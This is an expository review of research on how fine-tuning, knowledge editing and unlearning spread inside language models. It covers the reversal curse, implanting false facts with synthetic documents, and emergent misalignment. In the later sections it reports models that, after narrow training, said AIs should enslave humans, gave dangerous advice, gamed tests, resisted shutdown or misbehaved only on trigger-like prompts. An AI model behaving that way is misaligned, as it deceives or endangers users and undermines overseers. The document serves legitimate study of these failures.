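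| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: route score | Qwen: neighbours unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: route score | Gemma: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.794 | 88.9% | 0.568 | 89.7% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 64.7% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Target and the chosen set | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.700 | 90.0% |

Gemma's perfect score is meaningless because the model also fell to zero on a reasoning test. Removing a smaller set of facts avoided that collapse and still weakened the routes for inferring the target more than removing the target alone did. The same was true of the other four unlearning methods Wang and colleagues tried.

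These scores understate both the remaining risk and the loss of other knowledge. The route score is an average over many chains, but a single intact chain is enough to recover a fact. On Gemma, the search found about half as many valid chains as a search of a reference database built from the books, so many routes were never considered for cutting. The average score across the five methods on Qwen also fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. The neighbouring facts in the table exclude every fact that supports the target, so if DUMIC removed the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father, it would not count as a loss.

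### The cost to harmless knowledge

Better search can reduce accidental damage, but in the family tree, hiding one fact still conflicts with keeping others. To hide that Camila is Wyatt's mother and block even just the likely ways to infer it, an unlearning method must also hide either her marriage or who his father is. Both may be harmless facts that other people have good reason to ask about. Changing such facts would be over-reach in editing, but deep unlearning requires it.

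Unlearning also destroys harmless knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after. They built some from keywords in the removed text, such as questions about mixing ingredients in cooking when the text described mixing something hazardous. Up to 75.2% of these questions got incomplete or nonsensical replies. The figure reached 98.7% for a second set on broader topics, but a program had searched for questions that would make the models fail, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Standard tests had shown little damage to the same models. When Ko and colleagues retrained the models on the lost knowledge, new gaps appeared elsewhere.

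The conflict is sharpest for hazardous knowledge, because it rests largely on ordinary science. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a high-school chemistry course, from which a capable reasoner could derive formulas for toxic molecules. Removing all of that chemistry would make a model useless for much legitimate work. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model might rebuild a computer attack from basic programming concepts. It adds that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them.

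Users can also supply missing knowledge themselves. Models combine facts in a prompt much better than facts learned in training, so a user who already has part of the information may need only a harmless-looking explanation from the model to fill in the rest. No change to the weights can prevent this without also making the model worse at explaining ordinary science.

Unlearning is therefore most useful against specific items that are hard to derive from anything else, such as the molecular structure of a dangerous virus. For broader hazards it may make misuse harder, but developers also need filters on requests and answers, and controls on who can use the most capable systems. They should test an unlearned model on multi-step problems with written reasoning switched on. Safety tests of unlearning often use multiple-choice questions about the removed facts, but these cannot show whether the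 model can still work those facts out.

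## How a weight update spreads inside a model

Testing can show that a fix missed cases it logically covers, but predicting which ones it will miss requires knowing how training on one question changes the model's answers to others. A short calculation gives that change for a single small step of fine-tuning.

### Overlapping gradients

Let x be the patched example and x′ another question paired with its right answer. The gradient ∇L(x) is a list with one number per weight, which says how fast the loss on x would rise if that weight increased. A step of fine-tuning subtracts a small multiple η of this list from the weights. The loss on the other question then changes by approximately

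−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(x′),

where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Jeon and colleagues use this formula to compare a fact with its reverse, but it holds for any two cases. If the dot product is positive, training on x also improves the answer to x′. If it is zero, x′ stays as it was, and if it is negative, x′ gets worse. The approximation is good only for small steps. Over a whole training run the effects add up, and the gradients change after each step.

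The formula has no term for logical entailment, so an entailed case improves only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with the patched example's. The same rule applies to cases outside the patch. The answer that the football patch makes less likely is the correct one for the question about Messi's club in 2022. That question probably depends on many of the weights that the patch changes, so the patch could make the model get it wrong.

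### A worked example

Suppose a model consists of a single table of weights, W. It represents each question s by a list of numbers v_s and each answer o by a list u_o, and it scores o as an answer to s by computing u_o · W v_s. Each list is a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones.

Now train the model that A gives B. The gradient of the score u_B · W v_A with respect to W is the table u_B v_Aᵀ. Ignoring competing answers, one step of training adds η u_B v_Aᵀ to W, so the score of any answer o to any question s rises by

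η (u_o · u_B)(v_s · v_A).

The rise is therefore η times the similarity of the two answers times the similarity of the two questions. The table shows this calculation for the football patch, using made-up similarities.

| Question | Answer | Similarity of questions | Similarity of answers | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messi's club (trained) | Inter Miami | 1 | 1 | η |
| The same question, reworded | Inter Miami | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9η |
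| Who plays for Inter Miami? | Messi | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01η |
| Messi's league | Major League Soccer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18η |
| Messi's league | The French league | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18η |
| A club Messi does not play for | Inter Miami | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9η |

The patch improves the answer to the reworded question almost as much as the answer to the trained one, but barely changes the answer to the reversed question. It gives the right league no advantage over the wrong one, because both are equally similar to a football club. In the last row, the patch makes a false answer more likely because the word "not" hardly changes the list that represents the question.

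A real model has many layers, and training it changes the lists as well as the table and lowers the scores of competing answers. But the example describes one layer of a ROME edit quite closely. By the earlier formula for W′, the edited table's output for another input k′ changes by (v − Wk) times the ratio (c · k′)/(c · k). At that layer, how much the edit carries over to another input therefore depends only on how closely that input matches the edited one, as measured by c.

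### Proofs for simplified models

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model much like this one, in which each word has one random list of numbers that serves as both question and answer. In such a model, the reversed score rises by η times the squared cosine between A and B. For random lists of d numbers, the squared cosine averages 1/d, so with a thousand numbers per list the reversed question gains about a thousandth as much as the trained one.

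When the lists are long enough, the loss on the trained fact can provably fall arbitrarily low while the loss on its reverse stays high, even if the training data includes every other pair in both orders. Under the proof's assumptions, a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the design behind most language models, never gives the reversed answer a higher probability than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would. Training on "A gives B" and "B gives C" separately also does not raise the probability of C given A.

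The transformer proofs assume weights that start at zero, and all the proofs use facts made of single tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested the reversal result by training a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 60 missing reversals.

Proofs of this kind depend on how the model's weights are arranged. Zhu and colleagues merged two of the transformer's weight tables into one, a common simplification that does not limit what the model can represent but does affect what it learns. If the score is instead u_o · PQᵀ v_s, with separate tables P and Q, the overlap between two questions in P depends on the internal lists Qᵀv_s, which training can make more similar. For example, if the model learns that two people live in Paris, their internal lists can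 become similar, and later training on one person's language then also affects the model's prediction of the other's.

Ma and colleagues proved that separate tables alone do not remove the reversal curse. A model trained only on forward facts still scores all candidates equally when asked who Bob's wife is. They also proved that adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" lets their one-layer model find the right wife. The model gives "Alice's husband" the name Bob and the wife Alice. Bob also has the name Bob, so the model gives him the same wife. The proof assumes that "wife" and "husband" have exactly opposite representations. Real models only approximate this, which may be one reason Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached about 50% rather than 100%.

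Training a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words, on a fact in one direction can also help it answer the reversed question. Jeon and colleagues proved that in a one-layer version, learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" strengthens a stored link from B to A, which the model also uses to answer "B is ___". The gradients of the two tasks therefore overlap in that part of the model, an overlap that ordinary next-word models lack. In their experiments with one-layer models, the masked model answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions, depending on text length, while a next-word model answered none.

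The proof covers only the stored link, not the whole update. But Jeon and colleagues measured the gradients of all the weights they were training in LLaDA, a large masked model, and found that the overlap stayed positive throughout fine-tuning on forward facts. The probability of the reversed answer also rose steadily but stayed below that of the trained answer.

### True and false inferences from one mechanism

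If spread depends on overlap, a model should pick up false implications as readily as true ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested this with invented people. They divided them into five groups and gave each group a city and a language. The training data stated everyone's city but the language of only 20%. They then checked whether a fine-tuned model could supply the language for the other 80%.

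In one version the languages matched the cities, so people in Paris spoke French. In another, the researchers shuffled the languages. Three more versions paired unrelated facts, such as a person's country and preferred programming language. The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means first place.

| Pairing | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
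| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 1.18 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.19 | 0.77 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 1.64 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A model that could narrow the answer to the five languages but no further would average 2. Across the five models in the study, 17 of the 20 results for artificial pairings were better than that, some only slightly. The true pairing produced the best results, probably because the models already associated Paris with French.

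Huang and colleagues call the artificial inferences hallucinations, which is somewhat harsh, since every training example supported them and a person might make the same guess. The finding still matters for patches, because a model can turn an accidental regularity in the examples into a rule. In the contract patch, for example, it could learn to link refusal with tax.

The theoretical part of the study explains why so few examples are enough. With two separate tables, gradient descent tends to find solutions in which the combined table has a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few patterns account for most of the entries. Giving everyone in Paris the same language is such a pattern. Let m be the number of people per group whose language appears in training, and n the number whose language does not and who are used for testing. Under certain regularity conditions, the right language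 for a test person scores higher than every other answer by at least the smaller of 1 and √(m/n), on a scale where the margin for training answers is at least 1. With one training example for every three test people, the guaranteed margin is about 0.58.

When the two tables are merged, gradient descent instead favours a small sum of squared entries. This leaves the untrained entries at zero, so the lead over the other languages is also zero. The proof covers a one-layer model and applies equally to true and accidental associations. The evidence on large models shows that they behave as the theory predicts, but not that they work the same way inside.

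### Correlations in large models

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between the original fact and a related one for each edit in RippleEdits by computing the cosine between their gradients. They then edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and checked how well the related facts had changed. Gradient similarity correlated with how well they changed, with a coefficient as high as 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

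Some of that correlation may come from the difference between successful and failed edits, which is how Qin and colleagues explain the two clusters in their results. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, and they say they have not established a causal relationship.

Three kinds of failure fit the overlap account well:

- After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, as in the last row of the worked example.
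- Asked which language he speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria" again. That wrong answer had a higher gradient similarity to the edit than the right one, Arabic.
- Edits made in English or Chinese carried over poorly to the other language in Baichuan, a bilingual model. Gradient similarities between the two languages were mostly near zero.

High similarity therefore predicts over-reach as well as carry-over, and the measure alone cannot tell a developer which of the two to expect.

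Comparing internal activity takes less compute than comparing gradients, and needs no gradients. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) recorded the list of numbers in one middle layer as a model read the subject of each fact, then took the cosine between the lists for two facts. This cosine corresponds to the similarity of questions in the worked example. Across three models and five editing methods, its rank correlation with how much an edit to one fact disturbed the other ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

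These figures measure only the size of the change, so a fact that changes correctly counts the same as one that the edit ruins. Baser and colleagues also chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. Their measure is best suited to finding facts that an edit may damage, which a developer can then check.

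Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both the changes an edit should cause and the changes it shouldn't. Averaged over five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the edits also corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Edits corrupted more of the facts in this second group when the model represented them similarly to the edited fact. The damage was also greater when the model represented them similarly to one another.

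Wanted changes, by contrast, were most common when related facts were moderately close to the edit. They could become less common when the facts were very close, because nearly identical inputs then had to produce different answers. A table of weights can do this only if its output changes sharply between those inputs. The researchers describe these patterns as correlational because they compared naturally occurring facts and did not vary the closeness themselves.

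How a model already stores a fact may also matter. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can use in further inferences, from inert ones, which it can only recite. One test trains a model to link Paris with "crab" and checks whether it then links Munich with "crab" too. Such inferences worked better when a linear formula could read the relevant facts from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This predicted success better than whether the model could recall the facts, so showing that a model knows a linking fact is not enough to show that it can use it.

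### The order of the layers

Gradient overlap does little to explain why a model that has learned two facts cannot chain them. One explanation is that text passes through the model's layers only once for each new token, from first to last. If the second lookup needs the result of the first, the second fact has to be available in a layer after the one where the first lookup finishes.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this sequence in six Llama and Pythia models, using questions such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. To see what a model had worked out by a given layer, they copied its internal activity from that layer into a second prompt, written to elicit a description, and checked whether the model described John Lennon. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, went on to answer correctly, Lennon's name first became readable around layer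 9 on average. Yoko Ono's became readable at the end of the question around layer 14.

The researchers then studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both parts separately. In Llama 3 8B, the middle name appeared about three layers later in these failures, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. They took the internal activity from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it a second pass through the same layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so these percentages show how often the method could help if someone already knew which pair to choose. The result still suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge in layers the computation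 had already passed.

An edit to a single layer runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a developer changes Inter Miami's league in layer 5, but the model does not identify Messi's club as Inter Miami until layer 9, after the computation has passed the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J. The test used 240 two-hop questions from MQuAKE in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. The last column gives the results of a separate test of whether neighbouring facts stayed the same.

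| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Early edits worked better for first facts and late edits for second facts, as the layer account predicts. He and colleagues chose which layers to edit, so this is evidence of cause and not just correlation. Late edits also carried over less well even to new wordings of the same question, because the model's internal representations of a question and its rewording were less similar in deeper layers. Their cosine similarity was about 0.80 at layer 5 but only 0.50 at layer 25.

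They tried to fix this by writing the same fact into six layers, which raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact was the second step. The right answer to those questions is the edited answer itself, so better chaining may not be the only reason for the gain. For example, if an edit places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, a model that says "Spain" whenever the subject seems related will correctly answer "Which country is the world's tallest building in?" without combining the two facts. The collapse in neighbouring facts suggests that the edited model did something like this. When the edited fact came first, repeating the edited answer was wrong, and six edits did worse than one.

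Balesni and colleagues' models stayed at chance even when they learned the first fact of a chain in earlier layers than the last one, so storing facts in the right order of layers is not enough on its own.

Fine-tuning, unlike a ROME edit, can change every layer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) helps locate the changes that matter by running a model with its fine-tuned weights at some words of a sentence and its original weights at the others. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the name of the first person or thing and at the last word before the answer produced nearly the full effect of fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, the model performed about as it had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had thus changed both how the model processes a name and how its later layers retrieve the information associated with it. A question that starts from a different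 name may make little use of the first change, which is consistent with the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models store the two directions of a fact separately.

### Updates that affect every input

Some fine-tuning spreads much further than any of these facts. The worked example suggests how this could happen if the model also adds a list b, the same for every question, to the table's output. The score is then u_o · (W v_s + b), and training that A gives B also adds ηu_B to b. That addition changes the score of any answer o by η(u_o · u_B) on every question, no matter how little it resembles A.

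In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning often changes a model's activations mainly along a single direction. They used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B to choose either the risky or the safe option in a range of scenarios, without labelling the options as risky or safe. Afterwards, the model could report whether it tended to take risks. They also recorded what the added weights contributed at 40 points in two texts, one from the training data and the other an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along a single direction.

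To test whether this direction caused the behaviour, they replaced LoRA with a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and trained only that. It produced the wider effect at least as well as LoRA did. They suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk that it used in many tasks, and that training strengthened it.

The same method worked when the model had to identify a disguised city from its distances to other places, or describe a mathematical function from examples. In these tasks, the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared, so the change applied only to that subject. The account is incomplete, since neither LoRA nor a steering vector enabled the model to report a tendency to take risks only after a trigger phrase.

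A behavioural patch may spread widely when training can fit the examples by strengthening a general tendency the model already has. That would help if the tendency were honesty about dates, but a general reluctance to help with contracts would spread the same way, and so would the broad bad behaviour known as emergent misalignment.

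## Narrow training that spreads too far

Most of the edits described so far changed too little. But in other experiments, training a model on a few thousand examples of one task, or on a list of bird names, changed how it answered questions on unrelated subjects. These experiments are the strongest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, on 6,000 coding examples. Every answer contained a security flaw, and none warned the user about it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

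The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. It also gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) opens with a researcher asking the model for three philosophical thoughts. The model answered that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. Other answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. Their standard test has only eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often the model would give bad answers in everyday use.

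A lesson about code implies nothing about medicine, so this is over-reach. The code alone doesn't explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The model seems to have generalized the bad intent that the original examples implied. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the course version still misbehaved when a question resembled the training requests, so the control is weaker evidence than it first looked.

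OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs outside code, after training on wrong answers in any one of many subjects. A model trained to give bad advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in a reasoning model rewarded for giving false information or writing vulnerable code.

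### Outdated bird names

Harmless training data can also have broad effects. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, each training example asked the assistant to name a bird, and the answer was one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). After this training, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with a change, reports a much weaker effect in open models.

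The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and put the user name Michael in front of every request that was answered with an outdated name. After training on 600 such examples, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions from Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. They then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same request and received a name still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma, and stayed low for other users. The model that judged the answers was lenient, so the true rates are probably lower, but leniency alone would not explain the increase.

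Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the 600 examples, the outdated names always came with both a bird question and the name Michael, so training could attribute them to either one. The fraction of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)),

where n is the number of outdated examples, m the number of modern ones, and q how closely the two kinds of request match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the bird question and to the name. The formula assumes that a is much smaller than c, because a name is only a small part of a request. With no modern examples, L stays below a/(a + c), which is close to zero. Modern examples rule out the bird question as the cause, which leaves the name.

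This complicates the advice to add examples that separate one possible rule from another, because how far a model generalizes from an example depends on what else is in the training set. The modern bird names ruled out one explanation of the training data, but they also strengthened another that the researchers could easily have overlooked.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning can make a single fact spread widely. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three steps:

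1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including background and likely implications.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then plan, write and revise documents of each kind.
3. Fine-tune on 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They compared this with AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method, and with the best of 20 prompts written to persuade the model of the fact.

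One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test related reasoning, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. To test whether the model would keep to the false fact when challenged, they told it that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. A judge model decided whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous answers.

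Models trained on documents used most of the facts in all three kinds of reasoning. Prompted models did too, but they often gave up the facts when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Longer reasoning barely weakened the implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, even when the researchers told the model to look for contradictions.

The table shows which facts took hold after document training. The last column comes from a separate test of whether a simple classifier could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the internal activity of a smaller Llama model.

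| Kind of false fact | Example | Used in related tasks | Survived challenge | Classifier could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | Mostly | 2 of 5 facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
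| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Less often | Yes |

The first row is weak evidence, because the original model already gave many of those false events a higher probability than what really happened. Across the whole set, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

These results are much better than those of weight editors. But the documents were based on descriptions that included implications, so the model may have learned some of the tested consequences directly instead of inferring them. Training on written-out inferences raises the same problem.

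### The same kind of fact in the prompt

In the earlier experiments, models reasoned better with a fact given in the prompt than with one learned through fine-tuning. In Slocum and colleagues' work, prompted models also reasoned well but did not hold on to the fact. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) examines this difference.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model about it. The "belief rate" is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without saying it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 other facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

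The original model could use the fact despite its score of 0.09. When it did, it almost always added that the information came from the prompt, which the measure counts as a failure. Training mainly changed whether the model presented the fact as its own knowledge. Even this change did not extend fully to a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on about 90% of new facts but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

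Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. For most kinds of fact, the model with the fact in its prompt did nearly as well as these models on questions about consequences and rough estimates. It did worse when a question presupposed the true fact or a user pushed back. A prompt may be enough when a system needs to reason from a correction, but document training works better when the system has to maintain the correction after a user disputes it.

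### What separates these cases from failed edits

One possible factor is the variety of the training text. Slocum and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions were used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were all paraphrases of one description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved related reasoning. Giving AlphaEdit many more single-sentence versions of each claim did not consistently help. Earlier, *Taken out of context* (2023) found that models could not apply descriptions of chatbots after standard fine-tuning. Adding paraphrases of the descriptions let models apply them when this took one step of inference, and sometimes when it took two.

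However, only the right kind of variety helps. Berglund and colleagues' 30 paraphrases, all in the same order, did not help models answer reversed questions. Variety also can't explain the bird-name result, since that training data was very uniform.

A better explanation for why trained behaviour spreads is that the model already represents a trait or persona that fits the examples. It has no such representation for a new marriage between two invented people. Several experiments test this by intervening in the model. OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced such answers.

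*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares this explanation with a rival one, in which broad misalignment is a by-product of the weight changes that narrow training requires. In Qwen2.5-14B, training on four unrelated subjects used the same few directions in the model's internal activity, and these directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing them from that activity throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing them from the weight updates instead left it at 26.6%, which counts against the by-product explanation. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. These figures come from one model, but they fit OpenAI's results on GPT-4o.

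*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests whether training under one persona spreads further when that persona is close to the model's default. The researchers first trained a model to respond under another persona, such as "Competitor", the way it does by default. They then trained it to game its tests under that persona. A score for how well the gaming stayed confined to the trained persona fell from 34.6 points without the first stage to 2.0 with it. The score fell in all nine conditions they tried.

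Two other findings support the same explanation less directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterward. This correlation doesn't identify the cause. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work showing that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow one. That would explain why training produces the broad change even though the examples require only the narrow one.

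The remaining possible explanation is that training spreads by association, not by deduction. Huang and colleagues found some support for this, since their models extended accidental pairings to new people. But association does not reliably predict the direction of a change. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour teams from coastal American states and another to favour Southern teams, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but mostly in similar ways and with no clear partisan lean.

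Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent. Either effect would be common to both sets of examples. None of these studies gives a model the same information once as an association and once as a deduction, so this explanation has had the least direct testing.

### Whether narrow fine-tuning is typical

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much from these experiments about how companies train their main models. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give three reasons. Narrow data leaves most of a model's behaviour out of the loss, so nothing in training prevents odd changes elsewhere. It also makes the trained subject unusually prominent in the model's internal activity. Finally, what a model learns from narrow training may be more fragile than what it learns from broad training.

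When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation, the ordinary data mostly confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the bad examples. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

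Unexpected spread also occurs in commercial training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite Claude Opus 4.7, in which training data on business skills increased dishonesty, a problem discovered only after release. They also built 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who were shown a sample of the datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, and a leading language model did so in 86%. Guessing would have given 50%. Ye and colleagues searched for such datasets deliberately, so the number they found doesn't show how common the problem is.

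The objection is weaker for patches. Fine-tuning on examples of one fault is itself narrow training, so the experiments resemble it more closely than they resemble the training of a whole model. A developer who mixes those examples into a larger dataset should expect different results, including effects that appear only in certain contexts.

### Too little and too much change from one patch

Training changes a model's other answers according to what they share with the trained examples inside the model, whether or not the examples logically entail them. This makes emergent misalignment compatible with the reversal curse. In emergent misalignment, the effects of narrow training spread to almost everything, and a question about philosophy may be affected by training on a coding task because both draw on the same persona. In the reversal curse, training on a fact doesn't carry over to the same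 fact in a different order, which may share very little with the original inside the model.

The same training can therefore miss cases it should cover and affect cases it shouldn't. Betley and colleagues' model wrote about a fifth of its code without the flaws it had learned to write, yet gave bad answers on subjects unrelated to code. Singh found both failures together in models edited with ROME.

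Document training has both problems in a milder form. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts also turned up where they didn't belong. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in health policy. The web pages in the training mixture reduced these irrelevant mentions, as did a marker at the start of each document, but some remained. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

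The contract patch could also fail in both directions. The model might refuse to draft a contract that openly states an earlier effective date, but still explain how to set a computer's clock back before signing. Strengthening the patch could then increase the unnecessary refusals without making the model refuse the clock request.

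## Experiments on whether safety fixes carry over

Developers usually judge a safety fix by rerunning the tests that revealed the fault. Some repaired models have done well on those tests but still misbehaved when researchers asked the same questions in another format or gave the models tools. Other training methods have improved behaviour in situations that looked nothing like the training examples.

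### Repairs that held only on ordinary questions

Models with emergent misalignment are useful for testing repairs, because researchers know which examples caused the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tried three repairs:

- mixing good examples in with the bad ones
- training on good examples after the bad ones
- adding text to the bad examples that asks for the bad behaviour or gives an innocent reason for it

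With an ordinary prompt, the repaired models gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The table compares the share of misaligned answers already given for GPT-4o trained on mixed data with three other results.

| Training | Model | Standard prompt | Prompt like the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
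| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good conduct | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the first three rows, the altered prompt told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, the format for text in Python code. The prompt didn't mention security or wrongdoing, yet the misaligned answers were as broad as in the original experiments.

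The subject of a question can trigger misaligned answers, just as its format can. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes, and the fish recipes contained poison. It then gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

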